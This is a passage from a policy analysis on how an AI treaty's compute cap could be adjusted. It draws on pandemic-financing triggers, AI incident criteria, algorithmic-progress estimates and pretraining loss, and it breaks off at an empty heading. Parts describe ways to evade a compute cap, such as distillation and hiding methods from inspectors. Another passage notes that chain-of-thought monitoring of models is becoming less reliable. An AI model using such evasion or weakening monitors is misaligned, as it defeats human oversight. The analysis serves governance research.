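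Suppose that whenever one indicator is wrong, the other is also wrong half the time. Requiring both produces 85 correct alarms and 45 false ones, so about 65 percent of alarms are correct instead of 90 percent. This is still more reliable than using one indicator, but a treaty designed around the 90 percent figure would release states from the cap far too readily.

More frequent checks produce more false alarms. If the 10 percent false-alarm rate applies to each check, a panel that checks every quarter can expect at least one false alarm in about a third of uneventful years.

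### Two triggers for the same outbreaks

Disease emergencies allow a rare comparison, because a numeric trigger and one based on judgment were applied to the same outbreaks. The World Bank's Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility used the numeric one. In 2017 the bank sold bonds whose investors would lose some or all of their money to the world's poorest countries if an outbreak met set conditions. The bonds and a set of similar contracts called swaps provided up to $425 million in coverage, according to the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020). Donors paid $107.2 million in premiums.

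The judged trigger is the World Health Organization's (WHO) declaration of a public health emergency of international concern. The International Health Regulations, a treaty that binds 196 states, define such an emergency as an extraordinary event that poses a risk to other countries through international spread and may require a coordinated response. WHO's Director-General decides whether to declare one after hearing from a committee of experts. A declaration comes with recommendations to governments but does not itself release any money.

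Supporters of numeric triggers want to take the decision out of politics. Madhav, Oppenheim and Stefan (2025) argue in *Designing Trigger Mechanisms for Epidemic and Pandemic Financing and Response* that these triggers are fast and protected from pressure during a crisis because they carry out decisions made in advance. WHO's declarations leave room for scientific judgment when the data are poor, but also for worries about reputations and economic damage. Critics have found that WHO's committees apply the criteria inconsistently.

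The World Bank designed its pandemic bonds after the 2014 Ebola epidemic, which spread through Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone while donors were slow to pay. Michael Bennett, an official at the bank, said the bonds would have released about $100 million as early as July 2014, according to Lincoln Daily News' *World Bank launches 'pandemic bond' to tackle major outbreaks*. Money on that scale arrived three months later, after deaths had risen tenfold.

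The bonds paid nothing for the next big Ebola outbreak, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo from 2018 to 2020. By December 2018, confirmed deaths had passed the level for a first payment of 30 percent of the riskier class of bonds, according to *IBRD CAR 111-112*, the trade publication Artemis' record of the deal. By June 2019 there were almost 1,400 deaths, enough for a 60 percent payment, and the virus had reached Uganda. But the bonds also required a set number of cases or deaths in more than one country, Bennett told Strohecker, a Reuters reporter, and the outbreak remained almost entirely inside Congo.

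WHO was slow as well. Its committee advised against declaring an emergency in October 2018, April 2019 and June 2019, and the Director-General declared one only on 17 July 2019. A formula that counted deaths alone would have triggered a declaration about seven months earlier.

COVID-19 reversed the order. WHO declared an emergency on 30 January 2020, a week after its committee had failed to agree. The bonds could not pay until the outbreak met six conditions:

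- at least 12 weeks since it began
- at least 250 cases
- at least 250 deaths in countries that belonged to either of the World Bank's two main lending bodies
- laboratory confirmation of more than 20 percent of cases
- at least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries
- exponential growth of cases across those member countries

The growth condition delayed the payout. In early April the modelling firm AIR Worldwide, which did the calculations, found that growth was not yet positive. Artemis suggests this may have been because cases in China were declining. A second calculation found that the outbreak had met the condition on 31 March, but this was not reported until 17 April, 11 weeks after WHO's declaration. (Madhav and colleagues give a gap of about five weeks because they date the declaration to 11 March, when WHO first called COVID-19 a pandemic.) The bonds and swaps then paid 64 countries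 $195.84 million, the maximum for a coronavirus. All the money had arrived by the end of September.

| | Pandemic bonds | WHO emergency declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A modelling firm, using a formula and WHO data | The Director-General, on a committee's advice |
| Ebola in Congo, 2018–2020 | Never fired, and paid nothing | 17 July 2019 |
| COVID-19 | 17 April 2020, and paid $195.84 million | 30 January 2020 |

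Two outbreaks are too few to rank the two kinds of trigger, but they do show where the delays came from. The bonds required all six conditions at once. If each condition were met in 90 percent of real emergencies, independently of the others, all six would be met in only 53 percent. Madhav and colleagues think the growth condition probably came out of bargaining between poor countries, which wanted money quickly, and investors, who wanted indisputable proof. An AI treaty would invite similar bargaining, because the state that expects to use a clause will want few conditions and its rival will want many.

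The conditions also weren't independent, because the counts of cases and deaths and the share of confirmed cases all depended on how much testing countries could do. The poorest countries, which the money was meant for, often have the fewest laboratories and so the most trouble proving they qualify.

Whether Ebola in Congo counts as a missed event depends on what the bonds were for. Madhav and colleagues point out that the World Bank designed them for epidemics in several countries, so critics should have attacked the definition of the event, not the formula. That seems right. They also warn drafters against designing a trigger around the most recent crisis. The bonds fitted the 2014 epidemic, which crossed borders early, better than the later one in Congo.

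The facility also had a smaller "cash window" with looser rules, which filled part of the gap. The facility's steering body could release money from it at a government's request, and the window provided $50 million for the same outbreak in 2019. An AI agreement could have a similar provision, such as a clause that lets the parties start a review together even if no indicator has triggered one.

Another option is to attach a payment to WHO's emergency declaration. Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries, did roughly this in 2024 with a $500 million fund it can use within days of a declaration. Madhav and colleagues see a risk that officials will become more or less willing to declare an emergency once money depends on it. If a technical panel's finding released A from the cap, both A and B would have much stronger reasons to pressure the panel's members.

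WHO moved faster in 2026, but an early warning is of limited use if the people who receive it can't act on it. When the Bundibugyo virus, a cause of Ebola disease, spread in Congo and Uganda, WHO determined on 17 May that it was an international emergency, five days before publishing its emergency committee's first recommendations. Uganda had detected no new cases since 16 July, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). But Congo had recorded more than 12,000 cases and 5,900 deaths by 24 November, and insecurity was still hampering the response, according to Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026).

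### A second level of alarm

Until recently WHO had only one level of international emergency, which had to cover both a regional outbreak and a global catastrophe. *The 2024 Amendments to the International Health Regulations*, by Habibi, Eccleston-Turner and Burci, dates the agreement on a package of changes to 1 June 2024. The changes came into force on 19 September 2025 and added a higher level, the "pandemic emergency". To qualify, a communicable disease must already be an international emergency. It must also have spread widely across several countries, overwhelmed health systems and caused serious social or economic disruption, or be at high risk of doing so. Finally, it must require a stronger international response.

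In March 2026, WHO's polio committee unanimously concluded that polio was still an international emergency but not a pandemic emergency (WHO, 2026). It extended its recommendations for another three months. Polio has been an international emergency since 2014, so governments can learn little from that designation about what has changed.

An AI agreement could use two levels in the same way, with a review at the lower one and release from the cap at the higher one. But the parties would need separate conditions for each, or A would treat every review as a step towards release.

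### When should an AI incident raise the alarm?

Some researchers have begun to design such triggers for AI. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) recommends that governments set up domestic powers for an AI crisis, with trigger conditions defined in advance. The most detailed proposal is *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026), from a taskforce at the research organisation Arcadia Impact. It sets out eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response.

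An assessor works through the criteria in order:

1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Is it outside the scope of the rules, as military uses may be?
3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal a model's parameters, or did the developer lose control?
4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents, so that they should count together?
5. Has it caused harm of a recognised kind, and is that harm at one of the top two of five levels of severity?
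6. Does containing it require other countries?
7. Will permanent damage in one country have effects in others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

The possible outcomes are to escalate the incident, issue a lower-level alert or discard it. A "yes" to the third question leads straight to escalation, even if nobody has been harmed yet. Gomez and colleagues took this idea from WHO's rules, which require states to report any case of smallpox. They criticise existing laws for triggering too late. Under California's SB 53, for example, the theft of a model's parameters counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage, and the developer may never hear about that harm.

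The researchers tried the criteria on ten documented incidents. Five led to escalation, including a state-sponsored cyber-espionage campaign that used AI. Two led to alerts, and three were discarded, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. Two of the escalations, a wave of sexual deepfakes and psychological harm to chatbot users, depended on how the assessors scored harm. Neither reached the fourth level of severity in any category on the quantified scale, although both scored three in several. The assessors escalated them by treating many small cases as one large one.

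This was mainly a test for missed events. The team chose incidents that had already attracted attention, so the results are weak evidence of how often the criteria would raise a false alarm among the thousands of minor incidents an international body might receive. Some events may also leave no trace in the data. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado report that certain influence campaigns produced no signal in any developer's systems, and that only intelligence agencies and journalists detected them.

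For a treaty that caps training, the larger problem is that the criteria apply only after an incident. B's laboratory, which matched the old 10²⁷ models with half the permitted compute, has caused no harm and had no near miss, so an assessor would have nothing to assess, even though the cap no longer limits capabilities as intended. Incident criteria could supplement a trigger for capability surprises but not replace it.

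Some harms, such as the effects of chatbots on vulnerable users, have no clear beginning or end, so a trigger based on their presence would fire either permanently or never. Gomez and colleagues suggest measuring a normal rate and firing on an abnormal change, as banks do with losses from fraud. The same approach suits algorithmic efficiency, which improves all the time. A and B could agree on the rate of improvement they expect and start a review if the measured rate is well above it.

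## What should happen to a compute threshold when algorithms improve?

Before A and B can agree on an expected rate of improvement, they need to know how fast algorithms are improving now. Published estimates range from a factor of about 2 to a factor of about 60 a year. A compute cap might remain effective for most of a decade at the low end of that range, but for less than two years at the high end.

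Compute is still a sensible place to start. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has drafted a treaty to halt the development of superintelligence, would ideally limit capabilities directly. But a developer can find out what a model can do only after training it, and by then it may be too late to contain it. A training run's compute is roughly known before it starts, and an inspector can track the compute used and stop the run at the limit. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, adds that large runs are detectable because they need buildings and a great deal of power, and that governments can control who gets the chips.

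### Where the count leaks

Better training algorithms are the most obvious way around a compute cap, and the one in the opening scenario. Most of the others move work to places where nobody counts it.

One is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the capabilities of its "teacher", BERT, for about 3 percent of the training compute. The 3 percent excludes the compute used to train the teacher. If A and B count only the final run, a laboratory can distil an old 10²⁷ model into a new one that complies with the cap. If they also count the teacher's compute, many harmless models will break the cap, because developers often train on text that older models wrote.

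Another is post-training, the further training that turns a model that predicts text into an assistant, or into a reasoning model that works through a problem before it answers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) cites an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth about a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Drafters can count post-training compute toward the total, but a laboratory could still train a model to just below the cap and then improve it with techniques that need little extra compute. Epoch AI lists an estimate that individual techniques of this kind are usually worth 5 to 30 times the original compute.

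Finally, a developer can use more compute when running the model, for instance by having it reason for longer or make many attempts. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability that would otherwise take 10²⁶ FLOP of training may need only 10²⁴ if the model uses more compute on each answer. None of the EU, US and UK thresholds Ansari surveyed imposes any duty based on this compute. No change to a training cap would cover it, so the parties would need a separate limit on use, or capability evaluations that allow the model plenty of compute.

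### How fast algorithms improve

The best-known estimate comes from Anson Ho and colleagues, who in 2024 fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. It covers only pretraining, the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed 179 models on a single capability scale built from 38 benchmarks (standard tests) and estimated how much less compute a given score took each year. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (Scher, 2025) identified the least compute any model had used to date to reach each of a series of scores, and measured how fast that minimum fell. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without particular innovations and extrapolated the gains to larger ones.

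| Estimate | Yearly fall in the compute needed | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | Selected training innovations, 2012–2023 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | Pretraining, 2012–2023 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× (range 1–50×) | Benchmark scores of leading models, leaving out distilled ones |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10× (80% interval 2–50×) | All training compute, including post-training |
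| Scher | 16× or about 60×, depending on the average used | Catching up with scores that some model has already reached, 2023–2025 |

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Scher's "catch-up" rate includes everything that helps a follower, such as distillation from the leader and knowing that a capability is achievable. Progress at the frontier, where nobody has a stronger model to learn from, is probably slower. A and B need the catch-up rate to estimate how soon a laboratory under the cap could match the models from before the agreement, and the frontier rate to estimate how soon it could surpass them.

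The rest is mostly thin data. In the 2025 paper, Ho and colleagues estimate how much capability a family of models gains from extra compute (k) and how much leading models gain in a year at fixed compute (Δb). The yearly fall in the compute needed is then

e^(Δb ÷ k) = e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6.

The value of k comes from only three families of Meta's Llama models. Llama 2 alone gives about 4×, and Llama 3.1 alone gives about 20×. Scher's results vary even more, from about 2× a year to about 30,000× depending on the capability level, which is why the median (16×) and the weighted mean (57×, which Scher rounds to 60×) are so far apart. Scher expected 20× for the following year, with an 80 percent interval from 2× to 200×.

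Benchmarks may also overstate recent models' abilities, because developers tune for them and the questions leak into training data. The older 3× figure is based on the assumption that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting the resulting bias might shrink the estimated total gain by about a factor of ten.

### Gains that depend on scale

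Gundlach and colleagues give good reason to doubt the assumption behind all of this, that algorithmic efficiency is one number that applies to every model. They started from a 2024 estimate that pretraining had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When they tested the main innovations on small models, they could explain a gain of less than 10×. With published estimates added for the innovations they had not tested, the total was still below 100×.

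Most of the missing gain seems to come from innovations that matter more as models grow. The largest was the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach the lower of two performance levels in the experiments, and 29 times as much to reach the higher one. Extrapolating to the compute of 2023 gives a gain of about 352× from the switch. A better balance between model size and data contributed another 3.7×, and the other innovations included contributed about 2.6×. Multiplied together, these gains come to roughly 3,360×. The two scale-dependent changes, the switch to the Transformer and the better balance, account for 88 percent of that on a logarithmic scale.

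Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* illustrates the idea with an imaginary algorithm that doubles efficiency at 10¹⁵ FLOP and multiplies it by 1,000 at 10²⁵. A conversion factor measured at one scale can therefore be badly wrong at another. In the opening scenario, A cannot assume that the factor of 20 still holds at 10²⁶ FLOP, and it has even less reason to assume so at the lower cap its safety officials want.

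Scale dependence also makes the measured rate depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger Transformers with a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the model for each token. Compared with LSTMs, these models become about 63 percent more efficient each year. Compared with ordinary Transformers, they are always about twice as efficient, so the yearly gain is zero. For a treaty, the right baseline is the set of methods that developers had when the parties chose the cap, and no historical average measures gains from that baseline.

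### How quickly a cap erodes

If algorithms improve by a factor g each year, then after t years a permitted run achieves what would have taken

cap × gᵗ

at signature. For a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, the figure in MIRI's draft, and a rate of 3×, three years gives 10²⁴ × 27 = 2.7 × 10²⁵. The table repeats this for other rates. The last column shows how long it takes before a run at the cap can match a 10²⁷ model from before the agreement.

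| Yearly gain | Equivalent of 10²⁴ FLOP after one year | After three years | Time to match an old 10²⁷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1× | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 9.3 × 10²⁴ | 9.3 years |
| 3× | 3 × 10²⁴ | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 6.3 years |
| 10× | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ | 3 years |
| 60× | 6 × 10²⁵ | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 1.7 years |

Algorithmic progress starts to loosen a compute cap as soon as negotiators settle on the number. MIRI assumes its agreement would take one or two years to come into effect, so if algorithmic efficiency improves 3× a year, the cap would already be three to nine times looser by then.

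The parties could lower the cap as algorithms improve. After three years of improvement at 3× a year, the cap would have to fall to 3.7 × 10²² operations, and at 60× a year to 4.6 × 10¹⁸. A single chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would take about three years to reach the first cap and about three hours to reach the second. Inspectors might be able to police the first, with difficulty, but nobody could police the second. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) predicts that compute-based governance would eventually fail if algorithms kept improving, for example once one consumer graphics card was enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

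The 60× row is not a forecast for all three years, though, because it rests on a catch-up rate. Distillation can bring a model closer to its teacher's capabilities, but it can't provide capabilities that no teacher has. At 60×, laboratories under the cap would match the best old models in about 20 months, and would then lose most of the speed they had gained from distillation.

Even 3× might not last. If most of the gains came from applying a few ideas at ever larger scale, a cap on compute would end them. Gundlach and colleagues expect limits on compute, including regulatory ones, to slow algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* cites a review which found that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. New ideas might also become harder to find.

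There are reasons to doubt that the effect would be so strong. The experiments behind the scale-dependence finding used very little compute, mostly below 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the headline numbers extrapolate from them by several orders of magnitude. Epoch AI also notes that models improved over the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. Data on pretraining loss, which the next section examines, suggest that progress sped up during 2026. A cap on each run would also leave a laboratory free to do thousands of experiments below it, and efficiency would be the only way left to get ahead. Progress would probably slow under a cap but not stop, so it would be reckless for a treaty to depend on its stopping.

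MIRI proposes restricting research on algorithms. Monitors would let large permitted runs use only algorithms that existed before the agreement. Barnett thinks governments would need some such restriction to hold AI progress back for more than a few months. But an algorithm can be a few lines of code or an idea in somebody's head, so the checks might have to be intrusive. Barnett suggests tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly.

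### How existing rules change their numbers

Lawmakers have already had to decide how a compute threshold should change, though only for thresholds that trigger duties, not for caps. *Article 51* of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission must amend this threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary law, when necessary to reflect the state of the art, including algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware. The article sets no formula or timetable, so in practice the Commission decides when a change is necessary. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, which gives the EU some protection while the threshold is out of date.

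The Commission does not appear to have used its power to change the threshold. A review of the threshold was among its priorities for 2026 (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). In April it had still not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had asked for one (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026). Ansari's survey in September still gave the threshold as 10²⁵.

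It isn't obvious whether the threshold should go up or down. Bertuzzi wrote that tens of models would soon pass 10²⁵, and some experts want to raise the threshold to 10²⁶ so that it picks out only the leading models. But better algorithms make a 10²⁵ model more capable than it was when the EU chose the number, which is an argument for lowering it. Both positions are reasonable, because raising the threshold fits the aim of regulating the frontier and lowering it fits the aim of regulating a level of danger. A and B would have the same argument unless their treaty stated what the cap was for.

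California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including compute used for fine-tuning. The state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and recommend changes, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. The fixed date makes the review harder to postpone, but only the legislature can change the law, and the deadline doesn't require it to act on the recommendations.

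The US Commerce Department's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, restricted exports of the weights (parameters) of the most advanced closed models. Its threshold rose automatically with the best open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download. This makes sense for an export control, because there is little point in guarding a model that is weaker than a free one. The department announced in May 2025, before companies had to comply, that it was rescinding the rule, so nobody saw how the automatic adjustment worked in practice.

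A and B should not copy the direction of that adjustment. If their cap rose with the best open-weight model, a company in a third country could loosen it by publishing a better one. They could still make the adjustment automatic by writing a cap that falls on a schedule. If they expect algorithmic efficiency to improve 3× a year, the limit might drop from 10²⁴ to 3.3 × 10²³ after one year and 1.1 × 10²³ after two. Expected progress would then require no new bargaining, and they could keep the trigger for progress much faster or slower than the schedule assumes.

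### A trigger tied to a reference model

The parties could detect such a departure by naming a model and tracking the least compute anyone has needed to match it. Researchers have done this since at least 2020, when Hernandez and Brown found that matching AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, took 44 times less compute than it once had. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* warns that the result depends heavily on the choice of benchmark and score. Algorithms seem to matter little if the score is easy, because early models can reach it with a bit more compute, but they seem to explain nearly everything if the score is hard.

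A commenter on Scher's post made a forecast that A and B could turn into a trigger for review. It starts from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model from September 2025 that took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and scored 65.9 on a named index of benchmarks. The commenter predicted that a year later, the least compute needed to train a model scoring 65 would be about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, with an 80 percent interval from 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴. A and B could start a review if anyone matched the reference model with less than 6 × 10²² FLOP. If the forecaster is well calibrated, ordinary variation alone has about a 10 percent chance of meeting that condition in a given year, which is tolerable for a review but far too high for a release from the cap.

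Defining the event as a level of compute is safer than defining it as a rate. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the compute. This shows only that the two companies were not equally efficient, but annualised it would be an improvement of 5¹², or 244 million times a year. Tests for a change in the rate of progress can also be unreliable. Ho and colleagues built one for capabilities that, in simulations with moderate noise, could detect a doubling of the pace within two to three months. But in simulations with no acceleration, it raised a false alarm 38 percent of the time on average. On the historical record, it found a 1.95-fold acceleration in April 2024, just below the twofold threshold for a detection.

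Measuring the compute is harder than running the benchmarks. Outside groups such as Epoch AI depend largely on what companies disclose, and lack good compute figures for many proprietary models. Ansari found that the EU, US and UK regimes also all relied on figures that developers reported themselves. Tamper-resistant counters on the chips would help, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to deploy widely.

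There may be a simpler way for a cap near 10²⁴ FLOP. MIRI estimates that such a run costs around a million dollars, so a joint technical body could afford to repeat a disputed one. B would be reluctant to give A's experts its best training method, so the repeat might have to take place in B's own data centre. Inspectors would count the chips and hours used, then test the finished model without seeing the code.

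How a laboratory would try to cheat depends on what the finding triggers. If it leads to a lower cap, B's laboratories have a strong reason to hide their progress by keeping their best methods unpublished and using worse ones when inspectors are present. If it allows a state to train larger models, that state will want progress to look fast. It could distil the reference model, train on the test questions, or let the new model reason for much longer. The clause would therefore need to restrict distillation, require the test questions to be kept secret, and fix how much compute a model may use for each answer.

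The parties can also bias the trigger at the outset through their choice of reference model. If that model's developer used a lot of compute to make up for weak algorithms, others could easily match it with much less compute, so the trigger would go off early. One critic of Scher's estimate said Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B were models of this kind. Removing both lowered the weighted mean from 57× to 44× and left the median at 16×, so the objection did not invalidate the estimate. But a treaty with a single reference model would have no other models to average out the bias.

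Two or three references at different scales would be better, with at least one close to the cap. An innovation that helps little in a 10²² FLOP run may help far more at 10²⁴, and a trigger based only on small models would miss it.

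## Could pretraining loss serve as the measured limit?

A and B would have less need to adjust their cap for better algorithms if they limited how good a model is instead of how much computation went into it. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist suggested a way to do roughly that. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the pretraining loss of 13 OpenAI models and argues that developers should use this figure to compare models and to inform shared safety standards. Anthropic replied twelve days later with its own data and three objections. The figures cover a period in which progress may have sped up sharply, so they also test whether well-informed people can agree that a capability surprise has happened.

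### What loss measures

Pretraining loss describes only the base model, the model as it exists after pretraining and before post-training. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and gets rewards for good results.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". Do the same for every token in the test text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results:

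loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N,

where N is the number of tokens and p₁ is the probability that the model gave to the correct first token. If three correct tokens got probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, the loss is (0.11 + 0.69 + 1.61) ÷ 3 = 0.80. Another name for the same quantity is log-perplexity.

A loss of 0.90, about the level of OpenAI's GPT-4o on the company's test text, is equivalent to giving every correct token a probability of e^(−0.90), or 41 percent. At a loss of 0.69, the probability is 50 percent. A lower loss also means that a computer using the model's predictions can store the text in fewer bits, 1.00 per token at 0.69 compared with 1.30 at 0.90. Pachocki regards this general skill at compression as the source of a model's intelligence, which the other training methods mostly make use of.

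Loss appeals to A mainly because it reflects gains in algorithmic efficiency. If the base model behind B's efficient new model predicts text as well as those behind the old 10²⁷ models did, a loss limit that ruled out the old models would also rule out the new one, however little compute it took. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a post in which an employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, made a similar case for preferring loss to compute alone.

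### The proposal for common limits

The proposal came out of a wider argument among AI companies about slowing down. Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, from earlier in the autumn, set out three steps: companies should give embedded outside evaluators the same access as employees, democratic governments and industry should govern the pace of AI together, and the United States should seek coordination with China on safety but keep its export controls. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, restates these steps and outlines possible legislation. This would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves with little human involvement. Amodei still considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable.

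OpenAI's chief scientist had taken a similar position in September in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), which called for mandatory safety bars that auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. One worry was that OpenAI's main method of monitoring its models, reading the chain of thought they write out before they answer, was becoming less reliable. Better pretraining makes models much smarter even without written reasoning. That is a good reason to limit pretraining loss in particular, since it tracks a kind of ability that reading the chain of thought can't reveal.

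The November post was more specific. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes its key passage, which predicts "further transformative capabilities" once loss reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.70. Pachocki does not know what these capabilities will be and thinks developers may not be testing for them yet. A scheme based on the proposal, with 0.70 as an illustrative first limit, could work like this:

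1. The developers agree on a test text and a method of scoring.
2. They set the first limit at 0.70. Because lower loss is better, nobody may train a base model to a loss below that number.
3. Each developer measures loss at intervals during pretraining and stops before it crosses the limit.
4. Meanwhile, researchers work towards a stated safety milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors.
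5. When they reach the milestone, developers may continue to a second limit, which has its own milestone.

The trigger condition here is progress in safety research, so a capability surprise doesn't loosen the terms. Developers would just reach the limit sooner. This is a strength, but the proposal doesn't say who decides that researchers have reached the milestone, or on what evidence. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, doubts that anyone will soon find a way to produce strong evidence that going further is safe. Three of Pachocki's colleagues responded to early criticism by saying that OpenAI was not making a specific proposal.

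### Did a surprise happen in February 2026?

Two days after OpenAI published the data, METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two joined straight lines to them, leaving out an unreleased internal model that also appears on OpenAI's chart. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A developer would need about nine years to cut its loss from 0.90 to 0.70 at the earlier rate, and about 15 months at the later rate.

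The size of the change depends on how one draws the lines. METR now puts it at between four and ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. The ratio is large partly because the earlier rate was so low. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in loss, though they came out almost three years apart. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, which METR thinks may be partly because the loss had kept falling before then.

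Others question the measurement. The test text comes from OpenAI's own code, and the company admits there isn't much of it. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested that the shape of the curve might be an artifact, and pointed out that developers now focus more on code in training. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured openly available models on web text, code and miscellaneous data and found that the three sets of results correlated strongly, which is some evidence against Ord's point about code. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and its chart may not correct for this. The change could distort the earlier slope, but it happened too early to have caused a break in 2026.

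If loss did fall faster, one possible explanation is that delayed work arrived all at once, as the pseudonymous gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, had described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. Once OpenAI had solved its pretraining problems, it could apply ordinary human research from those two years and use computing capacity it had already built. gw estimates that GPT-6.2 Astra came five or six months after Spud. That was enough time for another very large training run, since outsiders usually estimate that such runs take three or four months. On this view, METR should have treated the backlog as the default explanation, although gw does not claim that it is definitely right.

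The timing fits the theory well, and 2027 will offer a test. If a backlog was the main cause, loss should fall more slowly that year as the backlog runs out. METR's two slopes average only about 0.06 a year over February 2024 to November 2026, which may be a better guide to the future if gw is right. A and B would have reason to start a review under either explanation, because the models are equally capable whatever the cause. But a one-off catch-up might call for a single adjustment to the terms, while a lasting acceleration might call for a much faster schedule of adjustments.

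### The indices that did not move

A sudden, large improvement in base models would be expected to show up in test scores, but neither the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which merges many benchmarks into one score, nor METR's own capability index shows a break in trend at the matching time. Three METR researchers offered an explanation on 5 December, which Techkoll summarises. Models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, for example to reason for longer. Improving this skill can raise benchmark scores when loss barely changes, and OpenAI's models have relied on this skill and on lower loss in different proportions over time.

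An invented example shows how this could hide a break. Suppose an index rises by 16 points a year, with 14 from better use of output tokens and 2 from better base models. If the gain from output tokens drops to 6 the next year and the gain from base models rises to 10, the index still rises by 16. The researchers call this a possible explanation, and it is plausible, though METR gives such notes less scrutiny than its full reports.

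The reverse seems to have happened two years earlier. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best ECI score began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024, around the time that reasoning models appeared, when OpenAI's loss was almost flat. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread that began in 2024, the writer nostalgebraist (2024) adds that the 2024 speedup came mainly from OpenAI. The pace of improvement in Anthropic's models roughly doubled too, but only in late 2025. Many people attributed Anthropic's speedup to AI agents that help with AI development, but nostalgebraist asks why it was not the same gain from reasoning training that OpenAI had seen earlier.

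Whether a trigger fired would therefore have depended on its wording. The table assumes that A and B signed before 2026 and had access to all the figures.

| Event named in the agreement | Would it have fired by the end of November 2026? |
|---|---|
| Loss falls at least twice as fast as 0.022 a year | Yes, on every published fit |
| Loss falls at least five times as fast as 0.022 a year | Depends on the fit |
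| A base model's loss falls below 0.70 | Apparently not, since OpenAI's post placed this in the future |
| A general capability index rises at least twice as fast as before | No |
| Progress speeds up because AI systems are doing AI research | Disputed |

Most participants in this debate accepted that OpenAI's loss had fallen faster, but disagreed about the cause and what it meant for capabilities. An agreement that named a measured change rather than a cause could have been applied without settling that dispute first. It would also be safer to name an amount than a ratio, because a sevenfold speed-up is much easier to reach from a rate near zero, while a fall of more than 0.05 in twelve months means the same thing for every developer.

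The loss data and the indices also suggest that a break in either indicator should be enough to start a review. A trigger that required a break in both would not have fired in 2024 or 2026. If the METR researchers are right, neither indicator was wrong in either year, because they measure different sources of progress.

All this assumes that A could see the data, but OpenAI published its figures about nine months after the break. Until then, no outsider could have invoked a clause based on them.

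### Anthropic's reply

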